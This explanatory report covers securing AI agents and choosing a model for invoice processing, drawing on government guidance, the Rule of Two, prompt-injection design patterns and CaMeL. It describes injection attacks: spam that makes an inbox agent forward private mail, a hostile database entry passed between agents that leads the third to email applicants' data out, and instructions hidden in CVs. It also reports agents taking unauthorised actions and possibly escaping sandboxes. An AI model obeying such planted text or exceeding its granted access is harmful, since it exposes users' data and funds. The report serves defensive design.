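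The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries wrote and published in May 2026, gives a fictional example of what can happen without such limits. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

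The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They want each agent to have its own identity and the system to check permission at every request instead of once at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations to start by asking how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks network connections unless somebody has approved them, and the organisation must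 be able to stop an agent immediately. The NCSC counts every key and logged-in session that an agent can use as part of its "blast radius", meaning what a failure could damage. It also warns that an agent might escape its sandbox and so, according to DIGIT, recommends several layers of isolation.

Restricting credentials isn't enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. The invoice agent needs some access to the payments system to create drafts, so a separate program should check each draft and, for example, reject any that names a supplier not on file.

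A team can test these outer controls without first finding an attack that fools the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already been fooled, and checked whether the controls blocked it. Some of these calls failed even without controls because the agent hadn't yet reached the data they needed, so the test also needs an unprotected run for comparison.

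### Human approval

A clerk already approves payments in the invoice system, but approval works only if the clerk has time to notice a problem. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person can miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

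The clerk sees about 95 drafts each working day, nearly all of them harmless. If the clerk had to approve every draft with the same click, the click would soon become automatic. It would be better to have a program flag the drafts that need attention, such as any with an account number that differs from the supplier file. If there were 20 of these a month and each took a ten-minute phone call, the checks would take just over three hours a month. The clerk should ring the phone number already on file, since a forger can print any number on an invoice. The approval screen should also show the payment record itself, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

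The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who has fooled the model could also persuade it that no approval is necessary. They want approval before any high-impact action, and they want actions to be reversible where possible. For example, if a payment doesn't leave the bank until the next morning, the company has a night to cancel it.

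### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot dangerous combinations of access. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session, the period in which the model keeps the same text in its context. If it needs all three, it shouldn't run without supervision.

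Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. This requires all three properties, because the assistant must read untrusted mail, have access to private data and be able to send messages. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by having the user check each outgoing message. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

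The invoice agent has all three properties if it reads email, sees the supplier file and creates payments. Accepting mail only from known suppliers would not remove the first property, because a criminal may control a supplier's mailbox. Keeping the supplier file away from the model is more reliable, since an ordinary program can do the comparison. The clerk's approval limits the third property, the ability to create payments. Using both changes protects the company better than using only one.

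The rule is useful in a design meeting because anyone can apply it in a few minutes, but counting three properties is crude. An agent with no access to private data can still fill in web forms and send spam. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege instead of replacing it, and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. Meta also expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as background work that human approval would disrupt.

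### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
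|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results; a hostile request can select the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document |
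| Dual model | A planning model uses the tools but handles outside text only as sealed variables; a second model without tools reads the text | Corrupt what is in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which calls tools and models without tools | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the final answer |

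One of their examples fits the invoice company well. An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the details to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions hidden in a hostile file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do is get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a realistic fake.

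The company could give each invoice to a fresh copy of the model that can return only a supplier, an amount, a due date and an account number. A program would reject a due date that isn't a date or a supplier that isn't on file. A hostile invoice could then falsify its own four fields but couldn't affect the other 1,999 invoices. This protection depends on tightly restricting the output. If the company added a free-text comments field, an attacker could use it to send instructions to the clerk or to another model that reads the output.

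The patterns give up some flexibility in return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. If the model never sees the query results, nobody can attack it through the database, but it also can't check whether the results answer the question and try again if they don't.

### CaMeL, one request at a time

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of the "code, then execute" pattern. It adds labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a task in which the assistant has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel's messages and send him the text "Meeting at 3pm".

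1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first step. It stores the messages in a variable and labels them as untrusted. The planning model never sees them.
3. The second step passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. If one message contains an order to forward the whole channel to a stranger, this model has no way to carry it out. But a message that gives a false address for Bob can still deceive it.
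4. The interpreter stores the address. Because the address came from the messages, it gets their untrusted label too.
5. Before the third step, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. If the policy accepts only recipients from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses to send the text.

The interpreter doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it, and it would block Bob's real address as well. The user could get the text sent by supplying the address or approving it. Similarly, *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) notes that a CaMeL policy can block a payment whose recipient came from an email. That would stop the invoice company's most likely fraud, but it would also stop every honest payment, because the account numbers on emailed invoices all come from emails. The company would have to take the account number from its supplier file and use the invoice only to work out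 which supplier to pay.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against the undefended agents and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL. The researchers set no policies, so the improvement came from the fixed plans alone. Fixed plans should hold up better against adaptive attackers than the trained-in defences that failed earlier, because clever wording can't add a step to a program the planning model has already written.

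The loss of harmless work is much greater. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the standard AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97. In 22 of the 48 failures, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and in the other 26 CaMeL's policies blocked it, although nobody was attacking.

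Payments seem especially difficult. CaMeL blocked 8 of the 16 banking tasks in that run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) likewise reports that turning on the policies halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company that read only the attack figures could easily underestimate how much work the policies would leave to its staff.

### What CaMeL leaves open

A fixed program controls which actions the agent takes, but it doesn't ensure that the data used in them is true. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change what the boss reads. Policies that check the data going into each tool stop some of these attacks, but someone has to write those policies.

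The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. A hostile instruction in the applicant database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request, including the hostile instruction, as coming from its user. The third agent therefore planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attacks in their benchmark succeeded.

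A program can also leak a secret through a variable it leaves unchanged. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays the same, so CaMeL doesn't label it secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Their own system tracks such cases and is supported by machine-checked proofs, although attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

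Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent along a branch already in its plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to click.

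### Do the limits remove the point of an agent?

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more than restricting access. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

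People buy agents to handle work that nobody can plan in advance. An agent that must commit to its steps before reading anything, and stop whenever a policy is in doubt, may be little better than an ordinary program. The CaMeL results support this concern, and so does *AgentDyn* (2026), which compared five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. All the defended agents built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than the undefended agent. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL's design, which suggests that developers haven't found the trade-off worthwhile so far.

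Newer designs lose less usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) describes a defence that holds back an agent's risky effects at the boundary of the system while the agent keeps working. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without the defence. On AgentDyn, the defence also made little difference when there was no attack (51.7% of tasks completed with it, 53.3% without). Under attack, however, it reduced the share of tasks completed there from 55.5% to 37.1%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL reduced usefulness less as the underlying models became more capable, and only modestly with the strongest.

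Many business tasks also need less freedom than a general-purpose agent has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant seldom needs outside text to decide which steps it takes, so a flexible enough plan would take away little of its usefulness. The invoice system does the same job 2,000 times a month, and its steps hardly vary. The objection is much stronger for agents that have to choose their next step from what they read, such as a research agent following up on what it finds or a programming agent responding to an error message. Their users will have to accept either more risk or more interruptions.

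### What this means for choosing a model

To decide how much a model's robustness matters, the team can assume that every attack on it succeeds and work out the worst result. If the surrounding design limits that result to a loss the company can tolerate, a capable but less robust model may be acceptable. Suppose the invoice model can only fill in four fields, a program takes the account number from the supplier file, and a clerk phones about every change. A hijacked model could then delay a payment or get the amount wrong, but it couldn't send money to a stranger's account. The company could reasonably choose the model that reads invoices best, even if another is harder to hijack.

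In a design like CaMeL, the team can choose two models for different strengths. The planning model must write correct programs. It reads outside text only if the user pastes some into the request, so its resistance to injection matters less. The quarantined model needs to extract facts accurately. It has no tools, so an attacker gains less by fooling it.

The model itself must be robust when the rest of the system can't limit the damage. An agent that negotiates prices with suppliers has to read their emails, know the company's budget and write replies in free text. If hijacked, it could reveal the budget in an ordinary-looking sentence, and checking the recipient wouldn't help, because the supplier is supposed to get a reply. The company should consider only models that do well against adaptive attackers, and have a person read each reply. If even the best model fails too often for the harm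 involved, the company should have its staff negotiate instead.

The same applies when the attacker only wants a wrong answer. A recruiter can have a separate model score each CV from 1 to 10, with no tools and no free text. That stops one candidate from affecting another's score, but a candidate can still hide instructions in their own CV to try to get a 10, because the model must be able to return that score. Only a more robust model, or a person who reads the CV, can help with that.

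Accidental errors get through in the same way. A program can reject an account number that doesn't match the supplier file, but it won't catch a model misreading €1,300 as €13,000, because both are valid amounts. The company could compare the invoice with the original order where one exists. Otherwise the company relies on the model's accuracy and the clerk's attention, so it still has to test how often each candidate model misreads ordinary invoices.

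## What do secure by design and secure by default require of AI developers?

In the designs discussed so far, the invoice company does most of the security work itself. It writes the program that checks the drafts, it keeps the supplier file away from the model, and it switches off audio input. A smaller firm with no engineers would buy invoice software and use it unchanged. "Secure by design" and "secure by default" are demands on the developers of such software, and both ideas are much older than AI products.

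### From fail-safe defaults to the 2023 principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One is least privilege. Another is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule permits it.

The argument for listing permitted tools rather than forbidden ones is that mistakes are easier to notice. Suppose an agent could use 30 tools and its owner wants it to use four. If the owner lists the permitted tools and forgets one, the agent fails at an ordinary job and someone soon complains. If the owner instead lists the 26 forbidden tools and forgets one, everything seems to work, and the gap may stay open until an attacker finds it.

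For years, many software makers shipped products with everything switched on, because that left customers less to set up. Windows 2000 Server installed a web server by default, and in July 2001 the Code Red worm used a flaw in it to infect about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Microsoft then adopted the slogan "secure by design, secure by default, secure in deployment", and Windows Server 2003 left the web server out unless the customer chose to install it.

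The current official version is CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which CISA wrote with nine other agencies from seven countries including the US. CPO Magazine's *New Security-by-Design and -Default Guidance Consolidates Best Practices* calls it unremarkable in content but the first international statement of the two ideas. It asks three things of software makers:

1. Take ownership of how secure customers turn out to be, instead of leaving them to find and apply fixes.
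2. Be "radically" transparent, for instance by publishing complete records of vulnerabilities.
3. Lead from the top, so that senior executives set security goals and pay for them.

The Title Report notes that an update in October 2023 expanded on these principles and added eight more agencies.

With the second principle, CISA warns readers not to treat a high count of published vulnerabilities as a bad mark, since it can also be a sign of healthy testing. The warning applies well to AI. A buyer who held the poor graphical-interface result in Claude Opus 4.6's system card against Anthropic, and preferred a developer that published nothing, would encourage developers to withhold such results.

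### One example of each

Under CISA's definitions, a product is secure by design if its maker treated customers' security as a core business goal before development began and built in reasonable protection against attackers. A product is secure by default if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, without extra steps or charges. CISA compares this to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

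The maker of an invoice product applies security by design if it lets the model fill in only four fields and has an ordinary program take the account number from the customer's supplier file. Customers can't undo this by mistake because it isn't a setting. If the product can also email suppliers about missing details, the maker applies security by default by shipping it with that ability off. An administrator who wants the ability has to read a warning before turning it on.

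A product can be secure by design without being secure by default, and vice versa. An agent that can run its commands inside a well-built sandbox, but ships with the sandbox off, has a good design and a bad default. A chatbot can have cautious default settings but a bad design if its model has access to every database in the company.

CISA also wants makers to replace "hardening guides", which list the steps for making a product safe, with "loosening guides", which list the settings a customer might relax and the risk of each. Many customers never read a hardening guide, and attackers can use it as a list of features to try to exploit.

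### Safe defaults for AI products

CISA wrote for software in general and didn't discuss models. Applied to AI, its advice leads to something like this:

| Setting | Safe default | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Loading model files | Read numbers only and refuse to run code | Some older files won't open |
| Tools | None until an administrator adds them | Time spent on setup |
| Output | The answer, without probabilities for the alternatives | A way to sort doubtful cases |
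| Access | Login required, even on an internal network | Quick demonstrations |
| Model version | Stay on the tested version until the customer moves | Some improvements arrive later |
| Risky abilities, such as running commands | Off, each with its own switch | Convenience |

The output setting has mattered in practice. In 2024 Carlini and other researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using information about token probabilities that the API returned. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The invoice company has a legitimate use for confidence scores, because it can send doubtful readings to a clerk. It could keep the scores on its own system, hidden from the people who send invoices.

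The version setting goes against normal practice. Ordinary software should usually install security updates automatically, since a patch rarely changes how the rest of the program behaves. But a new model can change any answer, so an automatic update may invalidate the customer's tests. A sensible compromise is to keep the model fixed and let the provider update the filters around it, although a new filter can also start blocking legitimate invoices.

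Each of the six switches is also a chance to get something wrong. CISA notes that every setting adds to the user's mental burden, and that ideally the safest behaviour would be built in, with no setting needed. A maker of invoice software, for example, doesn't need to offer a switch for running commands.

### PyTorch changes a default

PyTorch is one of the main software libraries for building neural networks. Its function for opening saved models, `torch.load`, relied on pickle, the format that can run code as a file loads. Users had to add `weights_only=True` to get a safer mode. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, describes how PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 and made the safer mode the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

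The restricted mode is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The loader can call only a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild plain blocks of numbers, and it can't import new code while it reads the file. To show why this mattered, mikaylagawarecki cites an incident at ByteDance, where an intern attacked large training runs partly by planting malicious code in saved models.

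The change stopped some files from loading, as the developers knew it would. Files that contain only weights still load, but those that contain a whole model object, which PyTorch already advised against saving, do not. For other kinds of content, the user has to approve each class by name, following instructions in the error message. CISA's guidance recommends accepting such breakage to put security ahead of compatibility with old files.

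Some projects switched the protection off. *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025), a patch for the speech software Coqui TTS, sets `weights_only=False` so that the software works with the new PyTorch. The packaging change *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* does the same for another tool. Anyone who installs either patched version gets the old unrestricted loading in that tool, probably without knowing it. Other projects explicitly request restricted loading. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* adds this request to scripts in Microsoft's onnxruntime, and the change also protects people still running an older PyTorch.

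According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could run code through `torch.load` in version 2.5.1 and earlier even in the safer mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed this, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the advisory to April, about three months after that release. Users who had followed the advice but stayed on an old version were therefore exposed the whole time.

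Even so, the change seems clearly worth it. Cautious users no longer have to remember a setting each time they open a file, and anyone who wants the unsafe behavior has to choose it in a line of code that a reviewer can search for.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray, an open-source program from the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across many computers. It accepted jobs over the network and ran whatever code they contained without requiring a password. When security researchers reported this in 2023, Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, since Ray is meant to run code and the company told users in its documentation to keep it inside a trusted network.

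In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray systems since the previous September. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters also held passwords, access keys and models.

Anyscale's position had some merit, because a login adds little on a truly closed network. But its warning was the kind of hardening guide that CISA wants makers to abandon, and it protected only people who read it and set up their network correctly. Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added built-in token authentication, which users initially had to turn on.

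### Who is responsible for someone else's model?

Suppose a software firm builds an invoice product on a hosted model and sells it to the invoice company. If a hidden instruction redirects a payment, the model provider, the software firm and the invoice company can each blame another. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 deals with this by assigning roles, and one organisation can hold several.

The model's maker is a "Developer". So is the software firm, because the role includes anyone who adapts a model or builds a system from one. The invoice company is a "System Operator" because it deploys the system in its own business. If it fine-tuned the model on its own invoices, it would also have a Developer's duties. ETSI also has a role for "Data Custodians", who control permissions and integrity for the data a system uses.

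Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must tell the people who use the system. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a vendor that doesn't disclose it is not following the standard. Operators must also assess the AI-specific risks of any outside component they use and carry out due diligence on any outside provider they work with. The invoice company therefore can't meet these duties by saying that its model came from a famous laboratory.

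The weak point is that ETSI only recommends that Developers share their test findings with operators. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and this provision uses "should". A small customer could therefore have a duty to assess a model but no right to see the results that would help, so it would do well to ask for them in the contract. CISA adds that when a customer decides to accept a product's risks, a senior executive should approve the decision in writing and the board should hear about it regularly.

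### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

CISA concedes that products built securely will still have vulnerabilities, but it is optimistic because it attributes a large share of them to a small number of root causes. Developers can remove some of these causes almost completely, for example by using programming languages that prevent most memory errors.

Prompt injection has no such cure, so for language models secure by design has to mean limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles for a similar reason. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they hoped to reduce both the number of flaws and the damage from each.

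The second difference is that nobody can fully specify what a machine-learning model should do. A programmer can state what a payment function must do with every valid input and test it against that, but no such specification exists for the free text in invoices, so testers can only check a sample. This makes one of ETSI's requirements hard to interpret. Developers and operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but a later provision allows for a higher level of risk remaining whatever controls they apply. Together, the two provisions presumably require protection in proportion to the risk, but an auditor could argue for something stricter.

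Like the NCSC, ETSI wants Developers to treat a major update as a new model. It also recommends that they help operators prepare for updates by offering early access and versions that stay fixed.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes also applies to refusals. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of what to refuse, which is close to giving it a list of forbidden things. Such a list tends to fail by allowing something it should forbid, and nobody notices. A fail-safe default needs a list of permitted things, which ordinary software around the model can enforce, for example by letting the model use only four permitted tools. Refusal training alone, however good, is therefore the wrong kind of default.

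### What ETSI asks of the choice itself

EN 304 223 comes closer than most official documents to regulating how a team picks a model. It requires a written risk assessment before the team builds anything, and several of its other provisions apply to the candidate models.

An operator that chooses a model that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the decision in writing. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. The operator must also assess the risk, put other controls in place and share the documentation with users. These requirements should favour models with a clear provenance, but hardly any developer of a large language model discloses its training data in detail. If teams read "well-documented" strictly, they will have to write a justification for nearly every candidate, and they may start copying the same text from one project to the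 next.

Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This is a good rule because it stops a team from relying entirely on a system card. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but it doesn't specify which evaluations to run, how many attempts to make or what result would be acceptable. A company could satisfy the wording by running an old list of fixed attacks, so one that wants a meaningful test should write an adaptive one into its own procedure.

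Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they release, document where public training data came from, and limit attacks through their APIs, for example by capping the rate of queries. Operators must give the system only the permissions it needs.

### Which rules are binding, and from when?

| Document | Binding? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's principles | No | April 2023 |
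| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only if a contract or law requires it | National versions due by 30 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for digital products sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| NIST's development framework and AI profile | Only if a contract or agency requires them | 2022 and 2024 |
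| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Still in Parliament in late November 2026 |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. It lists attacks to guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't define "appropriate". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, so the recruiter's CV model would have to comply, but it doesn't include reading invoices.

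The dates in the table are later than the original ones because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the delay is 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. A developer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so following EN 304 223 gives a developer no such presumption for Article 15, though it is good preparation.

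Lawyers disagree about whether the delay helped. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment postponed them without easing them. A company choosing a CV model today will probably still be using it in December 2027, so it gains little by ignoring Article 15 now.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of these models must give documentation to companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also protect them against theft and attack. Anyone who sells a high-risk system under their own name, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

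The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to putting CISA's principles into law. Manufacturers of hardware and software must ship products with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also check third-party components, including open-source ones, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act would cover invoice software that a customer installs but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website, so a buyer's legal protections depend partly on whether the software is installed or hosted. For products covered by both laws, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

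In the US, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists general practices, and a July 2024 companion document adapts them to generative AI. The companion document recommends that teams verify the integrity and provenance of a model they acquire and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. None of these documents is legally binding. For a few years, federal agencies had to get statements from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed the framework's practices, but in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement and left the decision to each agency.

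### The UK's plans

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government can't rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the planned changes to the bill include reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

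Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the resulting amendment to 19 October and says that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, so the detailed duties don't exist yet. The House of Commons considered changes made by the Lords on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament.

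Most of this concerns what happens after something goes wrong, but an earlier proposal could affect the choice of model more directly. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government raised the possibility of banning essential services from buying from risky vendors. A water company that had built its systems around one provider's model might have to replace it if that provider were banned.

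Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that how well mandatory reporting works will depend on who it covers and how the law defines an incident. She added that reporting is of little use if nobody notices the incident, citing an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to detect and disclose.

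### Have voluntary promises changed practice?

In May 2024, 68 software companies signed a pledge with CISA to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing default passwords, and many more signed later. Evidence of the pledge's effect is thin because companies reported their own progress and nobody audited it, so it is hard to tell which improvements they would have made anyway.

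AI companies made their own commitments to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was a little over half of the available points. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores may understate the companies' security, since a company might guard its weights well without disclosing it, but a customer choosing a provider can't take undisclosed precautions into account.

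There is clearer evidence for the effect of changing defaults. In October 2021 Microsoft began announcing that Office would by default block macros, small programs inside documents that criminals used to spread malware. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments had fallen by about two thirds by June 2022. Attackers moved to other file types, so total harm fell by less, but the new default affected many users who never opened the settings menu.

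CISA admits that taking responsibility for customers' security may make development more expensive, but says, without giving figures, that it lowers maintenance costs later. Even if CISA is right about the total, the savings may go to customers rather than the developer that pays for the safer design. Suppose a firm sells its invoice agent to 1,000 companies, an insecure default costs each of them an average of €900 a year in fraud, and a safer design would cost the firm €300,000 a year. The safer design would save the customers €900,000 a year in total, but the firm's accounts would show only the €300,000 cost.

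The firm could charge each customer €300 more, and every customer would still be better off. That works only if buyers can tell a safer product from one that is merely advertised as equally safe, and the problems with fixed attack tests suggest that many can't. Some also buy whatever is cheapest. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed to attackers who use AI to find old weaknesses.

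Regulation could correct this, though Baker warns against heavy-handed rules that make the UK less competitive. Her employer sells security products, so it has an interest in the debate, but the worry is reasonable for small developers and for volunteers who maintain open-source software. Another approach is to make the seller bear some of the loss. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product and can make its manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect. Those rules protect individuals, so a company that loses €20,000 to a redirected invoice payment would still have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

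## How can a team weigh the factors and reach a decision?

A company that will probably bear its own losses needs a way to compare candidate models before it signs a contract. NCSC and CISA list six considerations but don't explain how to combine them. A team can adapt the method used by officials who appraise public spending, who also have to choose between very different options and defend the choice afterwards. The team first drops any candidate that fails an essential condition. It then compares the expected costs of the rest, tests how far the answer depends on guesses, and records the decision with the dates and events that will trigger a review.

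### Essential conditions

In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, the UK Treasury uses the term "critical success factors" for the attributes that an option must have. An option that lacks one doesn't reach the shortlist, whatever its other strengths. For the invoice system, the conditions might be:

- Suppliers' contracts allow the company to send invoices to whoever runs the model.
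- The model reads at least 90% of a sample of past invoices correctly.
- Clerks can take over within a day if the model becomes unavailable.
- No message from outside can make the system change the supplier file.

The last condition depends on the whole system, so a model that fails it in one design may pass in another. The team should therefore compare complete designs. It should also treat the same model from two providers as two candidates. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by cost, suggests this approach to make comparisons more reliable.

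A condition rules out every model that fails it, whatever the model's other strengths. If somebody adds "must run on our own servers" out of habit, the team excludes all hosted models before anyone has worked out what it would lose by doing so. A good test of a condition is whether the company would rather have no system at all than one that fails it.

The Treasury suggests a shortlist of around five options, always including "business as usual", which here means clerks reading every invoice. That option stays in the comparison even if it fails a condition, because it shows whether the others are an improvement.

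### What a weighted score hides

One shortcut is to score each candidate on every factor, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. The table shows this for three candidates, with invented scores out of 10 and equal weights.

| | Rules and small classifier | Small self-hosted language model | Leading hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Confidentiality of invoices | 10 | 10 | 5 |
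| Control over updates | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Handling new layouts | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Resistance to attack | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 35 | 36 | 35 |

The small self-hosted model ranks first despite scoring 1 out of 10 for resistance to attack. Its high scores for confidentiality and control offset that low score in the total, but they don't stop a stranger from redirecting a payment. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK officials, warns that such methods let good performance on some criteria compensate for poor performance on others. Its partial remedy is to set an absolute minimum for each criterion, which works like the conditions above.

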